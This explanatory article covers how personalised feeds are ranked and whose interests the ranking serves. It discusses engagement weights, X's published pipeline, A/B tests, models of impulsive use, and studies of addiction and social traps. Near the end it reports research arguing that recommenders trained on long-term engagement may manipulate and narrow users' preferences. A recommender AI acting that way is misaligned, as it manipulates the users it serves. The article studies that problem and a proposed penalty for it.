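# Recommender System Objectives and Accountability to Users' Interests

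## How personalised feeds are ranked and whose aims they can serve

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a larger collection. These systems choose the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube or TikTok, the songs in a Spotify mix and the products on Amazon's front page. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query. It works mostly from records of what the user and similar people have done before. Some selection is necessary because a large platform may hold billions of items, too many for anyone to look through.

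Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Social media companies adopted recommenders later. For years, Twitter showed people roughly what the accounts they followed had posted or reshared. A feed that still works this way, with the newest post first, is called a chronological feed. Ranking by prediction became the norm during the 2010s. Twitter adopted it in 2016, the year ByteDance launched TikTok, whose For You page depends very little on whom a person follows.

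These systems mostly predict engagement, which is measured behaviour on a service, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Companies use engagement because the service can immediately record whether a person reacted to each post, which helps a computer decide what to show that person. A platform may also want advertising revenue, contented users or a better-informed public, but these goals are too broad to guide the choice of individual posts. Feeds without ranking have drawbacks too. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, points out that chronological feeds reward spam-like posting.

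Still, engagement is a proxy, and it matters what it is a proxy for. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) defines it as ordinary behaviour on a platform "thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders". The "or" means that a behaviour can count in the ranking because it makes money for the company, whether or not it does the user any good.

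### One post on its way through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its For You feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). With an update on 15 May, X described the system in enough detail to trace a single post through it (X, 2026). Suppose a local reporter posts about a planned bicycle lane, and an hour later Dana, who does not follow the reporter, opens the app.

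The system begins by loading Dana's recent likes, replies and shares and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidates from two sources. The first contains recent posts by accounts Dana follows, which excludes the reporter's post. The second contains posts from everybody else. For this source, one model condenses Dana's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers best match hers. If Dana has lingered over posts about buses and parking, the post about the bicycle lane has a fair chance of being kept. Speed matters more than precision at this stage because a slower, better model will assess the candidates later. According to Stray and colleagues, this stage usually selects a few hundred to a few thousand candidates from a pool that may contain billions.

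The system then filters out duplicates, posts past a certain age, posts Dana has already seen, paywalled posts she cannot open, and posts that come from authors she has blocked or contain words she has muted.

The remaining posts go to a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots. X adapted this one from Grok-1, a language model by xAI. For each post, the network estimates the probability that Dana will take each of fifteen actions. Eleven of them suggest interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, lingering or following the author. The other four are tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting, which signal annoyance. As the Knight First Amendment Institute explains, most large systems base such estimates on how people similar to the user reacted to similar posts. The estimates are poor guides to what a user will do on any single showing of a post.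 On most platforms people engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5 per cent. The predictions are far more accurate in aggregate, which is what matters to a platform that ranks posts for millions of people.

A ranking formula then turns the fifteen estimates into one number per post:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

To score a post, the system multiplies the probability of each action by that action's weight and adds up the results. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The system then lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts Dana does not follow, and selects the highest-scoring posts. It checks these again for spam, gore and deleted posts. A separate module adds advertisements, with safeguards on placing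 them near sensitive posts.

Other large feeds follow much the same order. *GoalRank* (2025) reports a test of a new ranking model on a short-video platform with more than half a billion daily users. The platform's ranking stage receives 120 candidate videos and passes six of them on.

### What a single weight can do

The formula combines predicted probabilities, which can be right or wrong, with weights that the platform chooses. The table compares the bicycle-lane post with a holiday photo from Dana's cousin to show how much the weights affect the ranking. All the numbers are invented. The middle columns give the number of actions the model predicts if each post were shown to a thousand people like Dana.

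| Action | Cousin's photo | Bicycle-lane post | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Reply | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| "Not interested" | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Score** | **10** | **6** | |

The photo wins by 10 points to 6. If only the weight on replies changes, from 2 to 10, the photo's score becomes 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 and the bicycle lane post's becomes 4 + 30 − 4 = 30. The order reverses even though Dana and the two posts are the same as before. The posts tie when the weight on replies is exactly 4. The new winner is also the post that twice as many people would dismiss.

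Companies often adjust their ranking weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, which noted that Twitter had already changed its weights once in the short time since it first released its code in 2023. The weights are not always in a formula that an outsider could find. Moehring and colleagues describe how some companies assign a value to each past behaviour and then train a neural network on the labelled records to produce the final score directly. These companies still decide how much a reply is worth, but that decision is in the training data, so somebody who reads only the ranking code would miss it.

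### Profiling and the data behind it

Every estimate in the table relies on stored personal data about Dana. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data to "evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", in particular to analyse or predict the person's performance at work, economic situation, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. Predicting whether Dana will reply to a post clearly fits this definition. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, uses the same definition.

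Platforms rank personalised feeds mainly using records of users' behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of more than half a million videos watched or skipped. According to Moehring and colleagues, platforms also use characteristics such as age, gender, religion, political affiliation and location, as well as context such as the time of day, survey answers and the settings a person has chosen. They add that many platforms collect records of what people do elsewhere on the web through small tracking programs on other companies' sites.

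A company can also learn a sensitive trait without asking for it or meaning to. Some years ago, Black subscribers complained that Netflix was showing them film thumbnails featuring minor Black characters. Netflix answered that it never asks for anyone's race. Both sides could be right, because a system that looks for patterns in viewing histories can infer something close to race. A promise to leave sensitive traits out of the data therefore offers less protection than it seems to.

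### The test behind the weights

Engineers cannot deduce from first principles how much a reply should count in a ranking, so companies use A/B tests. They randomly assign users to the old ranking or a changed one and keep the version that does better on a chosen metric. In the live trial of *GoalRank*, the platform split its traffic into eight groups of tens of millions of people each and ran every comparison for at least fourteen days. One of the metrics was App Stay Time, which the team describes as a key indicator of overall engagement. Pinterest's engineers reported in *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) that until recently they had tuned some of their weights by hand, through A/B experiments, "for maximal engagement".

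The real objective of a ranking formula is the metric the company uses to choose its weights when testing them. For example, a formula might give replies a heavy weight and time spent none, which suggests that the company cares about conversation. If the company chose those weights because they kept people in the app longer, the formula's purpose is to increase time in the app, and replies are a means to it.

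*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the social media company ShareChat, treats the weights as actions that a platform takes to maximise a "North Star", such as long-term retention, growth or revenue. Its method varies the weights at random, records the resulting reward, and calculates which weights would have earned the most. It deducts an amount for uncertainty to avoid choosing weights that only did well by chance in limited data. In trials on two platforms with over 160 million monthly users each, the method beat the existing alternatives on several key metrics. It is a good way to find weights once somebody has chosen the North Star, but that choice remains a business decision.

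At YouTube, AI agents now help redesign the recommender system. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested problems. In the inner one, a ranking model learns to maximise a reward that engineers have constructed from users' behaviour. In the outer one, agents built on Google's Gemini models rewrite parts of the system, including the definition of that reward, and live A/B tests determine which versions are kept. For instance, an agent might find in the logs that people watch shared videos for longer and propose a new reward on that basis. The paper gives the final goal sometimes as "long-term user satisfaction" and sometimes as "north star business metrics". These could coincide, but readers cannot check because the published instructions to the agents list the metrics only as Metric#1, Metric#2 and so on.

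The Chinese video company Kuaishou has been more forthcoming about how it measures success. Its paper *AgentX* (2026) reports that, over three weeks, a team of software agents turned 374 ideas for changing the company's recommendations into ten changes ready to launch. It reports gains of 0.561 per cent in the time users spend in the app and more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. Generating and testing ideas at this rate will also speed up the harm from a badly chosen metric.

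Companies do not necessarily maximise one metric regardless of its effect on others, though. Product teams set guardrails, which limit how far a change may worsen other measures such as safety or content quality. Stray and colleagues, several of whom work at large platforms, describe negotiations inside companies over whether a gain on one measure justifies a loss on another. The objective is then a set of metrics and the trade-offs the company accepts between them. The same technique can also serve non-commercial aims. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) explains how to weight user behaviours according to how faithfully they reflect what users value, how well they resist gaming by producers, and how noisy they are. When weights were chosen to benefit users, those that accounted for noise delivered more value to users than those that ignored it, and also reduced misinformation, although that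 was not an explicit goal.

The harder limitation is that a fourteen-day test can detect whether people stay longer during those two weeks, but not whether, a year later, they will be tired of the service or worse off for using it.

### Whose aims can enter

In *Recommendation Power* (2026), the lawyer Jens-Uwe Franck and the economist Martin Peitz, both at the University of Mannheim, give the most complete list of objectives a platform may pursue when it ranks. They start from a benchmark of independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend, and name fifteen other objectives that can pull a ranking away from it.

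| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate value capture | Third-party transaction monetisation; own-offer monetisation; end-user surplus extraction; sponsored recommendation; advertising inventory generation; preference learning |
| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; perception shaping; operational demand steering; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

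Engagement dominates public argument about feeds, but it is one of fifteen entries. A platform can also depart from independent advice for unselfish reasons, as when it ranks a popular but dangerous stunt lower to protect the public.

Users' own aims influence the ranking through follows, blocks, settings and survey answers, and through behaviour to the extent that it reflects those aims. The platform builds in its aims through its choice of test metric. A separate system often selects the ads, so advertisers rarely need to influence the ranking of ordinary posts directly, but they still affect it indirectly. Moehring and colleagues observe that on a service funded by advertising, longer visits mean more ads sold and more data for targeting the next ones.

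With sellers, the conflict can be put in a formula. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, consider a platform that scores each offer as

score = v − αp

where v is the estimated worth of the offer to this user, p is its price, and α is a number that fixes how much the price counts. Take two hotels, again with invented figures. The Anchor is worth 120 euros to a traveller and costs 100; the Belvedere is worth 150 and costs 140. With α = 1 the platform ranks by what the traveller gains after paying, and the Anchor leads by 20 to 10. With α = 0 it ignores price, and the Belvedere leads by 150 to 120. The order flips at α = 0.75. If the platform takes a 15 per cent commission, it earns 15 euros from a night at the Anchor and 21 from one at the Belvedere, so it has a motive to keep α low.

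Ranking the more expensive hotel first can maximise the combined gains of buyers and sellers. Franck and Peitz show that a planner who weighted those gains equally would also choose α = 0, provided that the offers cost the same to supply. The hotel would then keep more of the total. A traveller would object to being left to believe that the list was drawn up for travellers.

Authors can also pay directly for a higher rank. The code Twitter released in 2023 showed how much its paid subscription, Twitter Blue, raised a post's score. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, subscribing could double the score among people who did not follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. In the first version of Dana's feed, the cousin's photo led the reporter's post about the bicycle lane by 10 to 6. If the reporter had paid for Twitter Blue and the cousin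 had not, the reporter's post would have scored 12 and ranked above the photo, with no change in the predictions about Dana.

Creators who do not pay still influence the ranking, because they learn what ranks well and shape their posts accordingly. Platforms also sometimes rank with creators' interests in mind. Stray and colleagues note, for example, that a music service has to give lesser-known artists enough listeners to make staying worthwhile.

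Platform owners have been accused of using feeds to serve their own aims, but there is less proof than accusation. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, recounts critics' claims that Elon Musk, who owns X, has increased the reach of his own account and of accounts close to his views. Under the previous management, many conservatives felt that Twitter was restricting their reach. Governments have the most obvious means of influence, since they can order platforms to remove or demote material. They also suspect one another of using less open methods. In 2024 the United States Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok, partly from fear that the Chinese government could covertly steer what Americans see there.

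### Four readings of a user's interests

Whether a feed serves its users depends on what counts as serving them, and there are at least four possible standards. The first two are the preferences people reveal through their behaviour and the preferences they state when asked. The third is what they would endorse on reflection, if they knew the facts and had some distance from the moment. The fourth is their well-being, meaning what is good for them regardless of what they do, say or think.

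A user's behaviour, stated preferences, considered judgement and wellbeing can each call for a different feed. Stray and colleagues raise the case of a system that can infer that a user has an eating disorder, when research links dieting videos to bad outcomes for such people. They ask whether the platform may, or must, refuse to show her the videos she asks for. Suppose that late at night she watches clips of extreme fasting to the end, so a feed based on her behaviour would show her more. When the app asks which topics she likes, she ticks "dieting tips", by which she means something milder. Looking back over a month of her viewing history on a calm afternoon, she would want the dieting videos replaced with videos by people in recovery. It may also be that any video about food keeps her preoccupied with it, and that the best thing for her would be to put down the phone and sleep.

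Data on behaviour is plentiful, and it is not distorted by people's wish to look good to a questioner. But what people do may not reflect what they want, because they also act out of habit, do not know the alternatives, or have stopped expecting anything better. Facebook's own research found a gap between what people engage with and what they say they like. In a 2018 note that Moehring and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Economists model this conflict by treating a person as two selves, one impulsive and one deliberate.

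Asking users what they want corrects some of this but creates other problems. Only a small fraction of users see a survey, the wording affects their answers, and respondents adjust those answers to sound respectable. Companies use the few answers they get to train a model that predicts how everyone else would have replied, and they can then add the prediction to the ranking formula as a weighted term. This is a non-engagement signal, though it is still partly a guess based on behaviour.

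*Better Feeds* bases its proposals on users' reflective endorsement, although nobody can observe this directly. Moehring and colleagues define "long-term user value" as outcomes that fit a person's deliberative, forward-looking preferences, and they advise platforms to rely on signals that take thought or effort, such as settings, surveys and long comments. They concede that a long comment can be an impulsive rant. Well-being has the strongest claim to be what ultimately matters, but experts disagree most about how to define it, and using it as the standard gives a company the most licence to overrule an adult's express request. That licence looks attractive in the eating-disorder case, but less so if a platform hid political news from anxious users for their own good.

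A critic who shows that users dislike what they click on has therefore shown that two of these standards conflict. The critic would need separate evidence to show that the feed harms users.

### How outsiders can check

Outsiders can rarely tell a ranking's purpose from the ranking alone because, as Franck and Peitz stress, the same placement can serve several objectives. A more expensive hotel may top the list because it pays more commission or because guests like it. The ranking's effects are also hard to judge. One can compare it with another ranking while holding sellers' prices fixed, or allow for sellers to change their prices once the rule changes, and the two comparisons may lead to opposite conclusions about whether the ranking does good or harm.

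Auditors, who are outsiders or appointed examiners running a structured test of a ranking system, have six main methods. They can open test accounts that follow a script and compare what the service recommends to each. They can ask users to donate data, such as the viewing histories that people in the EU have a right to request, to learn what real people received. Volunteers can install a browser extension that records their feed as they scroll and, in some studies, reorders it. Inspecting the code can establish which behaviours enter the formula, though X's May 2026 description names fifteen predicted actions and gives no weights. Experiments inside the platform can isolate cause and effect, especially if the company exempts a random group from its changes for a year or more, as Moehring and colleagues propose, and lets an independent party verify the results. Finally, the law can require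 an audit. Under the DSA, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, which also covers their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to minors.

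## A model in which longer use can leave users worse off

A platform can measure whether a change to its feed makes people stay longer, but not whether they are glad they stayed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this problem. It starts with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without hesitation.

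Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it and, if that item appeals, goes straight on to the next. The reflective self knows roughly how much it wants to see, expects the impulsive self to interfere, and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
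- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

At first the reflective self wants to be there. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q) items on average. Each brings a net gain of v − W. Eventually the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to trigger the impulse. That adds p + p² + … = p/(1−p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each costs it W. The expected session length T and the expected net benefit S are therefore:

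T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app, and both T and S are zero.

Suppose Dana uses a video app, with v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5. On an average visit she watches five videos she wants to see and one she does not. Her net benefit is 10 − 1 = 9. The table shows what happens if the platform changes either q or p.

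| Feed | q | p | Videos per visit (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 6/7 | 11 | 4 |
| As hard to stop as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

Raising q to 0.9 or p to 6/7 lengthens the average visit from 6 videos to 11. The higher q more than doubles Dana's benefit, while the higher p cuts it by more than half. An A/B test that compared only session lengths would show the same gain for both changes.

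If engineers keep raising p, Dana's visits lengthen until they average 15 videos and she gains nothing on balance. Any further increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only p varies, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. The engineers would see engagement climb steadily and then lose one of their heaviest users without warning.

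The platform's only aim in this model is to make Dana as well off as possible, and advertising plays no part in its decisions. Its mistake is to infer her benefit from her viewing time. A volunteer who wrote a browser extension to reorder her feed based on her viewing history would make the same mistake. Removing the profit motive would therefore not solve the problem by itself, although a company that sells advertising has less reason to look for the error.

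### When time spent is a good guide

Making a feed harder to leave can sometimes help users in this model. Funnier videos may be both harder to stop watching and more valuable. Suppose that v = 3 + 0.8p, with W and q as before. Dana's benefit is 10 when p is 0 and peaks at 11 when p is 0.5. As p rises further, her benefit falls but her visits keep lengthening, reaching nearly 19 videos when p is about 0.93 and her benefit is zero. A platform that kept raising p to maximise viewing time would therefore help her at first but leave her worse off than at the start.

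Viewing time can also be misleading when impulse plays no part. Suppose Dana wants to fix a tap and p = 0. A set of short, clear tutorials with v = 3 and q = 0.8 gives her five videos and a benefit of 10. A padded series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 keeps her watching for ten videos, with a benefit of only 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items.

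Maximising engagement works well if a platform's content avoids both problems. Suppose that p never exceeds a small number a, and that every item's value lies within b of a typical value v₀. The user then loses at most 2bT + a(v₀+b)/(1−a) compared with the best feed, where T is the session length under that feed. If a and b are both 0.1, v₀ is 3 and T is 5, the user loses at most about 1.34, out of a benefit of about 10.

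Whether a platform should trust its engagement data therefore depends on how moreish its content is. To look for signs of this, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting reminders to take a break. Users who still want more will carry on, but those who are there only on impulse will often leave. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Longer visits by fewer people are another warning sign. The platform can also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the version of the feed with p at 6/7, it would learn that Dana wanted five videos and watched eleven. It should not simply minimise this difference, however, because the difference would also be zero for an app that nobody opened.

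Letting users choose the next video from a menu may not help them. A menu interrupts the flow of videos and gives the reflective self better options, but every thumbnail can also trigger the impulse. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of triggering it, a menu of ten has an 89 per cent chance.

### How much use people regret

The formulas do not determine whether real platforms lengthen visits by raising q or p. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect that they raise p. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behaviour will therefore become especially good at finding items that provoke these reactions, and the resulting clicks become its next training data. This is plausible, but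 Lerman does not measure the size of the effect.

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) measure unwanted use, drawing on an experiment they ran in 2020 and first reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

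Other participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, with no reward for using it. About 89 per cent set limits, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who was happy with all the time they spent on the apps would have no reason to pay for a tool that limits it.

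From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. The figure depends on their economic model and is about twice the reduction they observed among people with access to the limits. The estimated effect varies widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

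People can overuse a product and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all American users. They compare this with estimates that single platforms give American consumers between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. In the model's terms, most people seem to be like Dana when her benefit is 4. She still gains from the app, but much less than she could.

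The experiment also casts doubt on the model's premise that the reflective self foresees exactly how often impulse will take over. In the model, this foresight leads the reflective self to quit before it suffers a net loss, but participants consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones. Suppose Dana believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.95. She expects to watch 9 videos and gain 6, but she watches 24 and loses 9. She will keep opening the app until she learns from experience, and the harm until then can exceed what Kleinberg's formula allows.

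These findings provide only limited evidence about feeds. The researchers recruited volunteers through Facebook advertisements and guided them through setting their limits, so the tool would probably have had less effect if people had come across it in a settings menu. Nobody under 18 took part, and short-form video has spread widely since 2020. When the researchers reweighted their sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew. Above all, the experiment measured time on whole apps and did not compare one ranking with another. Allcott and colleagues call for research that separates features people would choose in advance to do without from features that are simply enjoyable, which is close to the distinction between p and q.

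### Staying because everyone else is there

The model also treats W, the value of time elsewhere, as independent of what other people do. If all of Dana's friends make their plans on Instagram, an evening without Instagram is worth less to her than it would be if none of them used it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Product market traps in social media* with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and told the students that a real offer might follow. They then asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to leave the platform together.

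| Average valuation of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs if the researchers also ask the others to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |

TikTok and Instagram make the average student worse off when judged by what people would pay for everyone to quit, even though they are valuable when judged by how much people would need to be paid to quit on their own. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who wished the platform would disappear from their social circle, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok said fear of missing out was their main reason for staying. When the researchers asked about a maps app as a check, only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world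 without it.

An invented example shows how a trap fits into the model. Let v be 0.9, q 0.8 and p 0.5. While few people use the platform, W is 1, so a visit would bring Dana a net benefit of −1.5 and she stays away. Once her friends have joined, W falls to 0.5 and a visit would bring her a net benefit of 1.5, so she joins too. She gets 4.5 from the time she spends on six videos, but the same time was worth 6 to her before the platform became popular. Joining is sensible once her friends have joined, but she is still worse off than if the platform did not exist.

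*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) appeared in a leading economics journal, and participants' answers in its experiment had real financial consequences. But the participants were students, who are unusually dependent on a shared social scene, and the average Instagram user would pay only $6. The answers about TikTok are also hard to reconcile. About 60 per cent of its users put a negative value on its presence on campus for the four weeks, but only 33 per cent said that they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps a month's break with all their friends appeals to users more than permanent abolition. The trap also doesn't depend on a ranking formula, since students could still feel unable to leave an Instagram that showed posts in chronological order.

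### The case that personalisation helps

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a randomised experiment at a large online retailer. Some shoppers saw products in an order tailored to them, while others saw the same list of bestsellers. Shoppers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. The researchers also inferred the retailer's objectives from its rankings. They found that the retailer gave some weight to its own profit, but personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what products are worth to shoppers and what they pay.

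This is important evidence that a company's interest in the ranking need not cancel out the customer's gain, but two points about shopping qualify it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out that the gains were unevenly spread among shoppers. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* warns that personalised rankings may lead pricing software to charge more, because cutting a price gains a seller less prominence when each shopper's list is based on that shopper's tastes.

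The result is harder to apply to social media. Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from what people search for and buy, so they assume that choices reveal what people want. That may be close to the truth for a considered purchase, but Kleinberg and colleagues dispute it for someone watching one video after another.

Vendrov and Nixon's essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* argues that popular recommenders optimise for measures only weakly related to what users care about. An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender raised a more basic objection in a comment on the essay. The engineer did not know how anyone would measure whether a recommender served its users' interests, and without a measurement could not tell whether Netflix or YouTube was doing anything wrong. The engineer added that people would certainly prefer the two services' recommendations to a random selection.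 Another commenter argued that the evidence of harm was poor, and Vendrov and Nixon conceded in a 2021 update that it was "quite weak and speculative".

The engineer is right to ask for a measurement, and critics have often been slow to supply one, but doing better than a random selection is a weak standard. Someone who had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they prolonged every visit replied that users should be better off because the recommender exists. That is a better minimum standard. Uğurel and Yabe set a stricter one for systems that suggest places to go. Such a system should make a suggestion only if the user is likely to gain from the trip after travel costs, or to do about as well as they would by choosing for themselves. So far they have tried this only on simulated travellers. Researchers have also begun to compare social media rankings directly, for instance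 by surveying Twitter users about the posts in their feeds.

The engineer also pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, so it has a reason to offer what people will pay for, regardless of how long they watch. The model partly supports this. Renewing a subscription is mostly a decision for the reflective self, and a service whose users differ in how they value their time elsewhere will keep more of them if it raises S. A subscription business therefore has better incentives than one that sells viewing time to advertisers, if it also chooses its rankings by how many people stay subscribed.

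### Who may say which self is the real one

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences, a perspective they state openly but do not try to prove. The amount of harm in their model depends heavily on this assumption. In the model, a video that Dana watches on impulse after the reflective self has had enough is worth nothing to her. If it were worth 0.8, because she is tired and enjoys silly videos, each extra video would leave her worse off by 0.2 instead of 1, and her benefit in the version of the feed with p at 6/7 would be 8.8 instead of 4. Most of the harm would disappear, although her behaviour would be the same.

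People may also judge their own pleasures too harshly afterwards. One critic of Vendrov and Nixon imagined a recommender that followed these judgements so closely that it removed all "unvirtuous fun" and people stopped using it. The engineer at Netflix described a version of this problem, in which people say they want uplifting documentaries but then watch reality shows about crime. If Netflix gave them the documentaries and they cancelled their subscriptions, it would be hard to argue that they really wanted the documentaries.

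Well-being measures do not conclusively favour the reflective self either. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, paying people to cut their use improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a modest gain that came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. The researchers found no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. People can regret an hour on their phones without being measurably unhappier for it, at least over a few weeks.

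The best argument for favoring the reflective self is that users often do so when they can choose in advance. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most participants set limits voluntarily. The experiment also suggests a way to decide case by case which self to favor, without asking an expert what people ought to want. The researchers randomly varied whether participants who reached a limit could override it immediately, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. If temptation fades quickly, somebody who still wants more after a two-minute wait is probably not acting on impulse, and the app should let them continue. Most of the tools built into phones let people override a limit immediately.

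Such tools do little for people who are unaware of their habits, and teenagers may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them. But the tools do not affect the 42 per cent of participants who did not want to change how much they used their phones. A platform that imposed the same restrictions on everyone would override the wishes of many people who are content with their use.

### Training a feed by refusing what it offers

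Users can also try to change the feed itself. A user who skips every celebrity video, however tempting, may train the system to stop recommending such videos. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. In the paper's model, the user's reflective self decides whether to play an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. The algorithm has a model of how each type of user behaves, estimates which type the user is, and recommends whatever will bring the most engagement.

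Shirali gives the example of a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Call the value of a calm track r(b) and that of the singer's track r(a), with r(b) the larger. If the listener always accepts the singer, she receives r(a) at every step. If she refuses, she gets nothing now but r(b) at every later step. Let γ be the weight she gives to a reward one step ahead compared with the same reward now. Refusing is worthwhile only if γ × r(b) > r(a), which is the same as requiring that

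1/(1−γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

The left-hand side is her planning horizon, roughly how many steps ahead she considers. If a calm track is worth 10 to her and the singer's is worth 8, she must look more than 5 steps ahead. If the singer's is worth 9, she must look more than 10 steps ahead, because she gains less by holding out. Listeners with shorter horizons give in and keep receiving the singer's music. The condition applies when the algorithm favours the singer by default and too few people want calm music to shift that default. If enough people want it, the algorithm is easier to steer.

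The task is easier if the listener can send a signal designed to lower her own payoff slightly. Suppose she can press a button to show disinterest, which lowers her payoff by 1, and the singer holds her attention for twice as long as calm music does. With values of 10 and 8, the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Pressing the button shows the algorithm what kind of listener she is, so she no longer has to refuse every song to do so. This works only if the platform acts on the signal, as Shirali assumes. He also assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them.

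Even on these generous assumptions, users have to train the feed themselves, and those with the most to gain from a different feed may be the least able to do so. A person who plans only a step or two ahead will appear to the platform to prefer the tempting item. Saying that users could have trained a feed better is therefore a weak defence of it.

### When a feed changes what people want

So far the user's tastes have stayed fixed. Real tastes change with what people see, and a recommender that plans ahead can increase engagement by changing them. If Dana has varied interests that are hard to predict, a system that aims to maximise engagement over many months may do best by first narrowing them to something it can reliably supply, even if nobody programmed it to do this. In *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), Carroll and colleagues argue that any system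 trained to maximise long-term results has an incentive to manipulate preferences in this way. Restricting a system to short-term goals does not fully solve the problem, because it can still shift people's tastes without planning to.

They propose instead that designers use records of past behaviour to estimate, before launch, how a new system would change its users. The designers would also define a range of changes they consider safe and penalise the system for changes outside that range. A longer version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), reports results for simulated users. Each column below shows scores for the same recommendations under a different set of tastes.

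| System | Tastes users have at the time | Tastes they started with | Tastes they would have developed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

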